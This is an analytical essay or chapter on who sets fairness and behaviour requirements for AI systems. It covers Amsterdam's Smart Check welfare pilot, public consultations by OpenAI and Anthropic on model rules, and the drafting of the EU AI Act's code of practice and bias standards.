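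Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023. *The Limits of Ethical AI* puts the end of the project in autumn 2024, but this seems to be a mistake, because the newsroom's own technical analysis and the other accounts give November 2023. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. City staff did much of the work, so the total is uncertain.

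### Five readings of the failure

De Koning did not think the results justified giving up. The city couldn't be certain that the model wasn't discriminating, but he wanted about 12 more months to test and improve it. He also doubted that the Participation Council would ever have supported the project, because there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefits system. He may be right, but people who have dealt with welfare investigators could have good reasons to be emotional.

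Hans de Zwart, a former director of the Dutch digital-rights group Bits of Freedom, had been advising the city informally and thought the problem could not be fixed. He had warned that reweighting by nationality might leave the model unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain neighbourhoods, and that such biases would be hard to detect. In November 2023 he formally advised the city to stop. He argued that the model unavoidably risked automating unequal treatment, and that the city had not shown it was useful enough to justify that risk. He suggested building an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied.

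The outcome did not surprise Van der Vliet, since the Council had opposed the pilot partly because of possible discrimination. When the journalists asked about bias among caseworkers, she answered that the Council had always said the existing system was discriminatory. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with low benefits, constant paperwork and its distrust of recipients, problems that no fairness metric for Smart Check would have addressed.

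Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, learned about the project only in March 2023, after staff had worked on it for years. She felt that the elected council was being informed rather than asked to decide. In her view, the city's many protocols obscured political questions, such as when profiling is justified and what counts as bias. She also asked what else the money could have paid for, such as more staff to contact people in person.

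Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, was uneasy about the cancellation. The city went back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found to be biased, and Berkers pointed out that this was also a decision. De Zwart's argument about hidden biases in ever smaller groups applies to caseworkers too. However, a caseworker can explain a decision to an applicant and correct it. Henk Kroon, who assists welfare recipients, feared that an algorithm would let officials "hide themselves behind digital walls".

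Berkers seems right that the model should be compared with the process it would replace, and de Zwart is right that the city had not shown the model was better. The Council's position doesn't depend on this comparison, because someone can object to both biased caseworkers and a biased model.

### Requirements on a live system

Smart Check met its fairness requirement in testing but failed it in use. A requirement for a system like this should therefore specify who will measure the gaps between groups after launch, how many applications they need for a reliable answer, and what result would end the pilot. It should also specify the population it applies to, because Amsterdam's model achieved something like an equal false positive share among past investigations but not among all new applicants.

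The city could have reduced this risk by running the reweighted model silently on all new applications for several months while caseworkers kept making the decisions. Checking a random sample of the unflagged applications would have shown how many cases the model missed. This would have taken longer and meant investigating some people with no grounds for suspicion, which the Council might also have opposed.

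The city could find bias only against the groups it chose to check. It corrected for nationality because the first test showed the most serious bias there, but no one at the city noticed that parents became worse off. The Participation Council could have helped, since welfare recipients probably know which families investigators tend to distrust, but it had left by the time the team reweighted the data.

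The Council's departure also shows a limit of advisory participation. The Council could change the list of features but could not stop the project, and once the city had rejected its main demand, staying would have meant helping to improve something it opposed. This isn't necessarily participation washing, because the members changed the model and the city published their objection. But by the time the city decided to stop the project, it had spent more money and run 1,600 people's applications through the model.

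A veto would also have had drawbacks. If the Council had been able to end the project in March 2022, the city might never have tested its caseworkers for bias and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. An intermediate option would be to require the elected council to vote publicly whenever representatives of the affected people ask for a project to stop. Under that rule, IJmker and her colleagues would have debated Smart Check a year earlier than they actually learned of it.

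The city has since changed its procedures, but affected people still have only an advisory role. In a reply to the local audit office, *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2023), the city executive promised that high-risk algorithms would need the executive's approval. In January 2024 the city council abolished the Participation Council after an evaluation found that the arrangement wasn't working properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). The official explanation does not mention Smart Check. *Wijzigingsbesluit verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025) gives clients or their representatives at least six of up to twelve seats on the successor body, whose task is again to give advice.

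Amsterdam's pilot alone doesn't show that participation fails or that fair welfare algorithms are impossible. The city tried one kind of model, one correction and one threshold, and nobody knows what another year of testing would have achieved. It is also unclear how much the Council contributed to the cancellation. Groot Wassink justified the decision by citing the risk of discrimination, which the Council had raised, but he also had the pilot's results and de Zwart's advice.

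There are few similar cases to compare with the pilot. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency based on five years of decisions, notes that independent evaluations of AI systems in actual public use are still rare. Amsterdam is also unlikely to be typical, because it opened its files when it was confident that the model was fair.

Some critics don't think more evaluations are needed before deciding. Amnesty International wants a ban on governments' use of risk-profiling algorithms and wants public bodies to stop using them immediately (Van Trigt, 2026). Bodaar, who had hoped Smart Check would show that the city could be fair, now says Amsterdam won't use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again.

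In Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a letter prepared in 2024, Groot Wassink acknowledged that the city could not entirely prevent human bias among caseworkers. He announced a pilot that would add random checks to those prompted by suspicion. Because neither a caseworker nor a model would select the people for the random checks, the results could show how common problems really are in each group, which the files used to train Smart Check could not. The city also promised a report on human bias in its welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed the report several times.

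## Public consultations run by AI companies

OpenAI and Anthropic have both consulted the public about how general-purpose models should behave. The people these models affect are harder to identify than those affected by Amsterdam's Smart Check, which was meant only for the city's welfare applicants. The same model might write a wedding speech in Nairobi, mark essays in Ohio and summarise job applications in Rotterdam, and its developer may never hear about most of its uses.

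### One set of defaults for everyone

OpenAI first published the Model Spec, its rules for how its models behave, in 2024. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes hard rules, which apply regardless of what a user or developer wants, from defaults, which people can change. One hard rule stops the model from helping someone make a bomb. Defaults are the model's best guess when nobody has stated a preference. A user has to ask explicitly for a one-sided essay, but the model can adapt its tone from hints.

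The model's answer depends on guesswork because its input rarely includes the user's full situation, what will happen to the answer, or what safeguards exist outside the conversation. By contrast, a bank's engineers can find out how the bank will use a credit score.

Adjustable defaults mainly help the person typing. For example, OpenAI says the model should generally "roast" a user who asks for it, despite a default against abuse. People who aren't in the chat, such as a colleague the user wants to roast or a loan applicant whose file an employee pastes in, can't change the defaults, so the company has to protect them with rules it writes in advance.

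### Two early experiments

In 2023 OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme gave ten teams $100,000 each to test ways for the public to help decide how AI should behave. Some teams found that people's views changed often, even from one day to the next, which makes it harder for a company to turn those views into lasting rules.

The same year, Anthropic used public input to train a model. Anthropic already trained its Claude models partly with a "constitution", a written list of principles that an AI uses to judge possible answers. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how about 1,000 Americans submitted 1,127 statements as possible principles and cast 38,252 votes on each other's statements, or about 34 votes per statement. The researchers kept the statements with broad support across different groups of voters and rewrote them as principles.

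About half of the ideas in the public constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. A model trained on it did as well on language and maths tests as one trained on Anthropic's version, and showed less bias in a test covering nine social dimensions, such as age, disability and religion.

Anthropic's experiment shows that a company can train a model on principles from the public without making it less capable. It doesn't prove that public participation made the model less biased, because Anthropic's staff could have written the same principles themselves.

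The method also favours principles that few people object to. Voters were split over whether an AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities, so the final list left this out. But a model still has to respond in some way when the subject comes up, and without a principle to cover it, the public has no say in what that response is.

### Ranking answers by the Model Spec

In February 2025, OpenAI reported in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that it had run pilot studies with about 1,000 people and wanted much broader public input. That August, it published a more ambitious study, *Collective alignment*, again with about 1,000 participants. They came from 19 countries, and about a third lived in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their answers in their own language.

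Each participant reviewed between five and 20 invented requests to a chatbot, rather than the Spec itself. The requests were chosen because people might reasonably disagree about the best answer. One asked whether a universal basic income would help the American economy. For each request, participants ranked four AI-written answers that represented different opinions about how to respond, and explained their ranking. They also rated criteria for a good answer and could add their own.

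OpenAI then had a reasoning model, an AI that works through a problem before answering, rank the same four answers by the Spec's rules. On average, people agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

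The high agreement on fairness in this study has little bearing on the fairness requirements of a lender or a welfare office, because participants chose between answers in a chat. A bank that used the same model to sort loan applications would still need a fairness metric and a tolerance, and the study covered neither.

### What the 80% measures

The 80% figure comes from comparing people's rankings with a model's reading of the Spec, and other readings are possible. OpenAI gives the example of a statement that the model should generally fulfil requests from any point on the opinion spectrum. Two careful readers could interpret that statement differently and so rank the same answers differently.

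The ranker had also learned from data on human preferences before the study. OpenAI thinks this probably influenced how the ranker interpreted the Spec. It may have ranked an answer first because people tend to like such answers, regardless of what the Spec requires. A simple check would be to have the same model rank the answers without the Spec. If it still agreed with people 80% of the time, that figure would be very weak evidence about OpenAI's rules.

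A follow-up gives some reason to suspect this. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) scored the original answers by the criteria that participants had rated or written. The scores matched the order in the crowd's average ranking for 61% of pairs of answers, compared with 50% expected from guessing. It isn't clear that OpenAI calculated the 80% in a comparable way. If it did, the ranker predicted people's choices better than their own stated criteria did. This could well happen if the model had already learned what people like.

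There is separate evidence that models interpret the Spec imperfectly without help. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) used GPT-5 Thinking, the model behind the 80% figure, to grade whether other models' answers complied with the Spec. The grades were more accurate when each test case came with a short note on what compliance meant, although in theory the Spec alone should have been enough.

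An average agreement rate can also hide who disagrees. If ten people each compare ten pairs of answers, a rate of 80% could mean that everyone disagrees with the Spec about two pairs, or that eight people always agree with it and two never do. The company might fix the first problem by improving a few rules, but in the second case, two people would be using a model whose rules they consistently reject.

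The study was too small to show whether people in different countries, such as Kenya and the Netherlands, disagreed about a particular answer. On average, about 17 people judged each request. If a third of them lived in the United States, about 11 came from the other 18 countries. The researchers could compare countries only by combining many requests. OpenAI says this work focused on preferences that people shared and leaves their disagreements to future research. Academic rating experiments suggest that such disagreements are often as large within groups as between them, so adding countries wouldn't be enough to capture them.

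### From disagreement to new rules

OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into changes to the Spec. In the fully automated version, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements and proposed new wording. It then tested each proposal with the ranker and kept those that brought the ranker's rankings closer to the participants'. The model produced many of the same proposals whether it read a large batch of conversations at once or only one.

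In the other version, a researcher read people's answers and proposed changes. A reasoning model then checked whether the participants' written explanations supported each change, contradicted it or didn't address it. The researcher noticed things the automated version missed, for example that participants would want the model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent. However, this version wouldn't work with a million participants, because a researcher couldn't read all their explanations.

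Both methods have to infer a general rule from opinions about particular answers. If people rank an answer about immigration last because it is long and dull, an automated system might propose a new rule about political balance. The system would count that rule as an improvement if it happened to move the dull answer down the ranker's list.

OpenAI did not check with the participants whether the proposed rule was what they meant, and lists this among the study's limitations. It probably could have, because 685 of the original participants came back for the follow-up study.

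Researchers then revised the proposals by hand during an internal review. The reviewers weighed the public's preferences against safety policy, product changes already under way and risks that the survey couldn't show. OpenAI had also said it was less likely to change rules that ranked higher in the Spec's hierarchy. The public therefore had the least influence over the rules that users can't change themselves.

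### What the company adopted

OwnYourAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), a vendor's summary of the study, reports the wording of one change OpenAI adopted and two proposals it did not. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports the same three outcomes.

| Subject | Decision | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Political content for a broad audience | Adopted | The new wording makes clear that it is allowed whatever the topic, including a specific politician or party |
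| Political content tailored to particular people | Refused | It could enable individual political targeting on a large scale |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | It needs more research and better safeguards |

The old rule already allowed "general persuasive political content", but readers might have wondered whether "general" referred to the audience or the subject, and whether a speech for a named candidate counted. The new wording settles this by referring to an "unspecified or broad audience". Both versions forbid exploiting a person's or group's characteristics to manipulate them.

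The new political wording is useful, but it only clarifies existing policy. OpenAI refused when participants wanted more tailored political content, which would have required a new policy. It also deferred allowing erotica, even though the public's view matched the company's own earlier intentions. Because of that match, a later decision to allow it would not be good evidence of public influence either. The political wording was only one of the adopted changes, and others may have been more substantial.

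OpenAI had a decent reason to refuse tailored political content. Someone who ranks four answers to one request sees a helpful letter to a voter, but not the millions of letters that a campaign could send. Much of the risk would fall on the people who received those letters, not on the person who requested them. Following the survey here might therefore have harmed people who did not take part in it.

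But OpenAI designed the survey, and it could have described the risk of mass targeting to some participants and checked whether they still wanted the content. Without such a test, nobody knows whether the public preference that the company overruled was an informed one.

### Asking people for their reasons

Hitzig and colleagues used the same data to find out why people preferred certain answers. Participants had rated each criterion from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). After removing unusable material, the researchers published all the remaining criteria, about 15,000 for 986 requests, including those that contradict each other. They also made a condensed version with up to four compatible criteria per request.

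One request came from a manager who thought women were too emotional for leadership and wanted a legal way to avoid hiring them. The full list includes two positively rated criteria that the condensed list omits. One is that the answer should state a clear moral objection to discrimination, and the other is that it should keep a neutral tone and not scold the user. Under the condensed list, the model should warn the manager about legal risks, challenge the stereotype, mention the business advantages of women in leadership and not encourage men-only job adverts.

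A company could easily train a model on those four points. They would also somewhat help women who might apply for the job but aren't part of the conversation. But the condensed version no longer shows that people disagreed about whether the model should take a moral position.

The process did not always remove conflicts. For a parent who wanted to talk to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay, the condensed criteria require a neutral tone without personal opinions, but they also require the model to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. Many people would agree with the second requirement, but it isn't neutral, and in some countries it would be very controversial. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the condensed list often reflects the dominant views among their participants.

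The full list has a different weakness, which is that each new criterion was rated only by the person who suggested it, because participants couldn't see each other's suggestions. In Anthropic's exercise, by contrast, a good idea from one participant could win votes from many others.

When the researchers used the full list to score an AI answer, they gave each criterion that the answer satisfied a weight of

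average rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4)

and divided the total by the highest achievable score. The fourth root gives widely rated criteria more influence, but not in proportion to the number of people. If 16 people give a criterion an average of 5, it contributes 5 × 2 = 10 points. If one person writes a criterion and rates it 9, it contributes 9. This protects unusual opinions, though it also means that one enthusiast can count for almost as much as 16 moderate supporters.

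To test the scores, Hitzig and colleagues had 982 people rank new answers to 140 of the requests. These were the 685 returning participants and 297 new ones from 31 countries. When two answers had different scores, individual participants preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The scores predicted the group's average ranking better, ordering about 75% of pairs correctly.

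Hitzig and colleagues present the criteria as a tool for studying disagreement, not as a target for training. They warn that a model trained to satisfy such a list might learn to meet the criteria only superficially. The follow-up had about as many participants as the first study, so it was not the much broader consultation that OpenAI had hoped for.

### Public input in later versions of the Spec

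By March 2026 OpenAI described collective alignment as one of the public feedback mechanisms it was investing in. It said many changes to its Model Spec had come from feedback forms, public criticism and efforts to gather democratic input. It also argued that a model can't work out from intelligence alone which trade-offs to make between values, so people need written rules they can debate. This argument is close to the theoretical case for treating specification as a political matter.

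OpenAI's decision-making is mostly internal. Anyone at the company can propose a change, and "cross-functional stakeholders" approve the final text. The term seems to refer to the company's own departments, such as research, legal and communications. Outsiders can criticise the text but have no role in approving it.

One of the three goals in the October 2025 version of the Spec (OpenAI, 2025) is to protect OpenAI from legal and reputational harm. This is a normal aim for a business, but it makes OpenAI a party to some of the disputes it decides, since an answer that embarrasses the company may still be the one a user needs.

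On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. People affected by that work can't instruct the model, but under "care" it is supposed to consider them, which includes attending to their circumstances.

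*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked the public where they disagree with the balance between the values in its Model Spec. OpenAI also said it would keep revising the Spec as it learned from research, use and feedback. The public can comment but has no share in the decision. The form on OpenAI's page *The Model Spec Feedback* is marked as closed.

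Broad values may be harder for the public to comment on than specific rules, because almost everyone supports honesty and care until the two conflict. Good examples can show how the company would resolve such a conflict. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show what the model should do in difficult cases. If that is right, a member of the public could agree with every example and still not know what the company had decided about the difficult cases.

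Mowshowitz also objects that OpenAI cut back guidance on loving humanity and being curious when it retired "style" rules, and argues that loving humanity is not a matter of style. Whoever is right, classifying a rule as style makes changes to it look less important to discuss with the public.

A model may not follow a rule even if the public wrote it. Guo and Wolfe tested six models on 596 prompts covering the text-based parts of the Spec, and the models' compliance rates ranged from 72% to 89%. GPT-5 Thinking scored highest, but it was also the grader and may have favoured its own answers. OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully follow the October version either. To measure a consultation's influence, a company would have to test the model before and after the change, as Anthropic did.

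### The participatory ceiling

Suresh, Tseng and colleagues argue in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (2024) that a "participatory ceiling" limits what any consultation on a general-purpose model can achieve. A community can meaningfully shape a system if it knows what the system is for and what could go wrong. Participants have little of this information about a model meant to work for everyone, everywhere, so they end up discussing abstract principles or isolated examples.

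The August 2025 study fits this description fairly well. Participants could say which answer about a basic income they preferred, but OpenAI couldn't ask them about their local welfare office's use of the model because it didn't know the office was using it. More participants would make the percentages more precise but wouldn't solve this problem.

Suresh and colleagues therefore propose participation at three levels:

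- The foundation is the general-purpose model itself.
- The "subfloor" is shared infrastructure and rules for one field, such as health care, finance or journalism.
- The surface is a particular application, such as one bank's tool for assessing loans.

At the middle level of the proposal, borrowers' groups, lenders and regulators could agree on test data and forbidden variables for all credit tools built on general-purpose models. A small bank could use the results without holding its own workshops, and borrowers' representatives would not have to repeat themselves at every bank. At the surface level, applicants could still challenge how a particular bank used its tool.

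However, some decisions can't be delegated to these levels. If a model has learned to associate certain names with bad credit, every bank that builds on it may inherit the problem, and only the developer can retrain the model. The hard rules also apply to every user in every field, and the layered approach doesn't determine who writes them.

OpenAI uses personalisation to accommodate its varied users. It also suggests that future work could define several sets of defaults, each reflecting different perspectives and values. This would help users who find the standard model too cautious or too blunt, but it would help people other than the user less, because a user could choose the set of values that protects those people least.

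### Assemblies outside the companies

In 2026 critics called for citizens' assemblies independent of AI companies. In a citizens' assembly, randomly selected people hear evidence from experts, discuss it, often over several days, and make recommendations. If the assembly were independent, someone other than the company would choose the participants, the questions and the experts.

An assembly would address several of the weaknesses that OpenAI identifies in its study. The company chose the prompts, which it says shaped the feedback. Participants judged each answer without weighing one principle against another, so they could support erotica without considering the safety of children. They had little time to deliberate, and OpenAI worries that a process with so many automated steps may not seem legitimate. An assembly could spend a day on tailored political content, hear from a campaign manager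 and a specialist in online manipulation, and then read the proposed rule before voting on it.

An assembly would be slower, though, and OpenAI usually writes the Spec for behaviour that it expects within about three months. An assembly of a hundred people could discuss a question properly, but it would represent the world's users even less well than the 1,000 people in the survey did. A large survey could find the rules that people dispute, and an assembly could then discuss those rules in depth.

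Independence also has a practical drawback, because the company has most of the relevant information. Only OpenAI knows how often its models fail to recognise a user's intent, or which safeguards it can build by the next release. An assembly without access to these facts might demand something impossible. But if the company chooses which facts the assembly sees, it regains much of the influence that independence was meant to remove. As a workable compromise, the company's staff might run the assembly's tests, as Amsterdam's staff did for the journalists.

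The hardest question is what a company would have to do with the assembly's proposals. A binding vote would worsen the problem of unaccountable participants, because a few randomly chosen people would have power over a product used in many countries. A purely advisory vote could end like the Participation Council's letter to Amsterdam. A company could commit in advance to publish the proposals in full and to either adopt each one or explain its refusal within a fixed time. In August 2025 OpenAI gave reasons for refusing two of the public's wishes, but it did so voluntarily, and it had written the proposals itself.

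## Writing fairness rules under the EU AI Act

OpenAI broke no law when it rejected some of its survey participants' wishes. Rules under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, have legal consequences, so companies, campaigners and governments had good reason to argue over the wording. Some of that argument is on record, so the Act helps show what happens when many parties write requirements together.

Article 10 of the Act applies to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, score borrowers or assess welfare claims. The company that develops the system, called the provider, must examine its data for possible bias and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce it. The article does not specify a fairness metric or how much bias is acceptable. Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias?*, argue that lawmakers have in effect outsourced these decisions to standards bodies whose expertise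 is mainly technical.

General-purpose models have separate rules. Providers must document these models, and providers of the most capable ones must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms specific to those models. The Act left the details to a voluntary code of practice.

### Thirteen drafters and a thousand participants

The European Commission's AI Office organised the drafting and appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. The groups covered transparency and copyright, the assessment of systemic risks, technical ways to reduce those risks, and companies' internal governance of them. Participants could comment at meetings or in writing within two weeks, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The experts released drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The final Code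 came out on 10 July 2025, about two months late.

Sources give different figures for how many people took part. The European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) reports that nearly 1,000 attended the online opening meeting. The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), issued when the code was published, gives the total as "over 1,000 stakeholders". Gil Gasiola's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) gives more than 1,400. This higher figure may include the almost 430 submissions to an earlier consultation, which would count many organisations twice.

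The European Partnership for Democracy's *Democracy and Electoral Processes* (2025) puts civil society at 11% of participants and industry at nearly half. The group gives no source for these figures and doesn't explain the "other" category it includes. The figures are not official, though they might come from the AI Office's opening presentation to participants about the applications.

In January 2025 Google complained to the Commission that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation with the campaign group LobbyControl, argues that developers had much better access. The AI Office invited them to dedicated workshops with the chairs, while about 350 other organisations had to rely on larger meetings. In those meetings, participants submitted questions in advance and voted on them, and the AI Office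 normally considered the top ten. Dinah van der Geest of the rights group Article 19 said that people could react to speakers only with emojis.

Both complaints could be true, because a group can be outnumbered in the main meeting and still meet the drafters alone at another. The Commission's explanation is that the Code was mainly addressed to developers. That is a fair reason to ask developers which tests are feasible, but not to withhold the minutes from everyone else, as Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said happened. Civil society got its own workshop only after the third draft, and van der Geest said officials told them that only minor changes were possible by then.

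Neither side was satisfied with the final text. Andrews's *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* quotes an industry association that found it too prescriptive and beyond the scope of the Act. Several members of the European Parliament complained that significant late changes were made without consulting Parliament, although most providers had reportedly received the full final draft. *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, by the human rights organisation WITNESS, calls the result more balanced than earlier drafts but says the private sector's interests still came first. Complaints from both sides don't prove that a text is balanced, since it can dissatisfy both and still favour one.

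### How discrimination moved between drafts

The treatment of large-scale illegal discrimination changed several times:

| Version | Treatment of discrimination |
|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | On the list of systemic risks that signatories must assess |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Still on that list, but a new optional category covers other risks to fundamental rights |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Moved to the optional category |
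| Final Code, July 2025 | Not among the four default systemic risks, but providers must consider fundamental rights when looking for further risks |

*First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) listed discrimination as a risk alongside cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. Google and Microsoft then sent EU governments lobbying papers that used identical wording to ask for discrimination checks to become optional. Under the third draft, which made this change, providers would have had to check for discrimination only if they themselves judged it reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's "high-impact capabilities".

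*Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), an open letter to the Commission, objected that the third draft of the Code had reduced fundamental rights to voluntary measures in an appendix. The final Code partly reversed this by restoring fundamental rights to the types of risk a provider must consider, but its four default risks are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Brando Benifei, who had led Parliament's work on the Act, said that he and others had secured important provisions on fundamental rights.

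Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that the technology companies got what they wanted. The timing is consistent with that, but the chairs may also have had a legal reason. The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to high-impact capabilities, and discrimination may not qualify because much weaker models discriminate too. But the same definition also lists effects on fundamental rights, so either version could have been defended legally.

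None of the versions in the table defines a fairness requirement for discrimination with a metric and a tolerance. A thousand participants and 13 experts spent nine months on the more basic question of whether providers must look for discrimination.

### What the drafting records can prove

In December 2025 the researcher Mateus Carvalho asked the Commission for its records of the drafting, in a request published on AsktheEU. The Commission took about two months to send a substantive reply, which asked him to limit the request to 15 documents. It held far more, including minutes of five workshops and hundreds of feedback forms.

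| Draft | General feedback forms | Separate forms on risk assessment |
|---|---|---|
| First | 354 | None listed |
| Second | 229 | 150 |
| Third | 158 | 107 |

The number of general forms fell by 55% between the first draft and the third, though some participants probably moved their comments to the separate forms, so participation may have fallen by less. Participants may also have grown tired, run out of time or been satisfied with the changes. Comments on Oliver and colleagues' *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) closed 19 days after its release, which is difficult for an organisation with one person following the process.

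Someone with all the forms could list what each organisation requested and check which requests appear in the next draft. A match would not show that the organisation's comments caused the change, because the chairs might have already planned it or heard the same request from a government. If industry's requests were adopted more often, that could also be because industry asked for smaller changes.

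A distinctive phrase is better evidence of influence if it appears first in one organisation's comment and then in the next draft. The identical wording in the Google and Microsoft papers is evidence that the two companies coordinated or copied from the same source. Influence in private meetings may leave no written trace, and no record can show what welfare applicants would have asked for if someone had invited them.

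The chairs could have made their reasoning easier to check by publishing the main requests and why they accepted or refused each one. RadioVal, which had only a tiny fraction as many participants, kept a record of this kind for its 218 requirements.

### Standards that count as compliance

For high-risk systems, the details come from harmonised standards, which are technical documents that a recognised European standards organisation writes at the Commission's request. In May 2023 the Commission asked two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards for the AI Act, and their Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) took on the work.

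Harmonised standards are voluntary, but once the EU's Official Journal lists one, a provider that follows it gets a presumption of conformity: authorities assume that its system meets the corresponding legal requirements unless someone shows otherwise. A provider that doesn't follow the standard has to demonstrate compliance another way, which is usually harder. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the Code of Practice doesn't create this presumption. Even so, 21 companies have signed it in full, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

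The committee's wording can therefore matter almost as much as the law's, and critics question who writes it. *Big Tech’s influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*, a second-hand summary of research by Corporate Europe Observatory, reports that 55% of 143 JTC 21 members represented companies or consultancies and 9% represented civil society. The unofficial proportions for the Code are close to these. High fees and the time required make it hard for small organisations to take part.

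A civil society organisation complained to the European Ombudsman that standards bodies don't have to name the people who write the standards and don't publish minutes, according to IOI's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) had earlier defended the process by saying that CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct, which members hear about at the start of every meeting, includes transparency. Reminding members of the code doesn't tell outsiders who writes the standards. On 27 November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission for more openness, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

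Outsiders can comment on a draft standard during a public enquiry, and national standards bodies then vote on it. The first draft of the quality management standard drew 1,288 comments and failed its vote, as ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports, so the committee had to rework it. In October 2026 the revised version became the first harmonised standard under the Act.

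To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that delayed AI standards could skip the final vote after a successful enquiry, with comments held over for the next version. If they use this shortcut for the bias standard, a disability organisation could point out a serious flaw in time and they could still publish the text unchanged.

### Who should choose the metric

If JTC 21 wrote a single fairness metric into its bias standard, applicants everywhere would have the same protection, and a provider couldn't search for a metric that its model happens to pass. But two metrics can give opposite results, as they did in Amsterdam, and a committee of engineers has no special authority to decide which result matters more.

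According to Davis and Schmidt, the committee arguably lacks the legitimacy to answer such questions itself, but if it waits for stakeholders with opposed interests to agree, it may wait forever. Its text could also end up too vague to help anyone, or too rigid for the variety of systems it has to cover.

Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed a way around this in *Three pathways for standardisation and ethical disclosure by default under the European Union Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). Standards would set minimum requirements for testing, documentation and public reporting, and people with legitimate authority over the particular use would make the ethical decision. For example, the supplier of a credit model might have to publish its approval rates, false positive rates and positive predictive values for each group. A regulator or court could then decide which gap was unacceptable.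 Disclosure only helps if somebody has the power to act on it, since a rejected borrower can't change the metric a bank uses.

The draft bias standard, prEN 18283, adopts roughly half of this idea. It opened for public comment in October 2026, and Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, describes what a provider would have to do:

1. Identify the groups at risk, starting from the grounds of discrimination in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.
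2. Choose a metric for each risk and justify the choice.
3. Set the tolerance for errors before testing.
4. Record all of this in a "bias profile", which becomes part of the system's technical documentation.

The third step stops a provider from finding a gap of seven percentage points and then declaring eight acceptable, but only if the provider has not already run the same test privately.

Only the provider and the authorities see the bias profile. In Napolitano's example, 100 people from each of two groups apply for a job, and 50 in one group and 20 in the other are qualified. One provider might recommend 30 people from each group. Another might recommend 80% of the qualified people in each group (40 from the first and 16 from the second). Either provider could write a respectable justification for its choice. A qualified applicant from the first group has a better chance with the second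 provider, but she would have no right to know in advance which approach a provider had chosen, or why.

Most providers of high-risk systems will assess their own compliance, without an outside audit before launch. The draft requires testing of a system's data and output but only recommends testing of its real-world outcomes. Amsterdam's reweighted model passed its tests and then failed in live use.

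The draft's scope raises a more basic problem. According to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the German standards body DIN's entry for the draft, the scope includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer" (the deployer is the organisation that uses the system). That phrase leaves out the people the system judges, who are the most likely to object to a bias that the provider and deployer are happy with.

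In a test of Facebook's job advertisements in France, women made up 93% of those who saw an advertisement for preschool teachers and 6% of those who saw one for mechanics. Meta told the French equalities regulator that its algorithm simply looked for the people most interested. A provider that believes this may not consider the pattern unwanted. The French regulator and its Dutch counterpart both found discrimination, so equality law can cover discrimination that a provider's own specification leaves out. But they acted only after the campaign group Global Witness had investigated.

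### What deployers owe the people affected

The rules for AI in employment, education, credit and welfare were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports, partly because the standards were late. AI built into regulated products such as medical devices has until August 2028.

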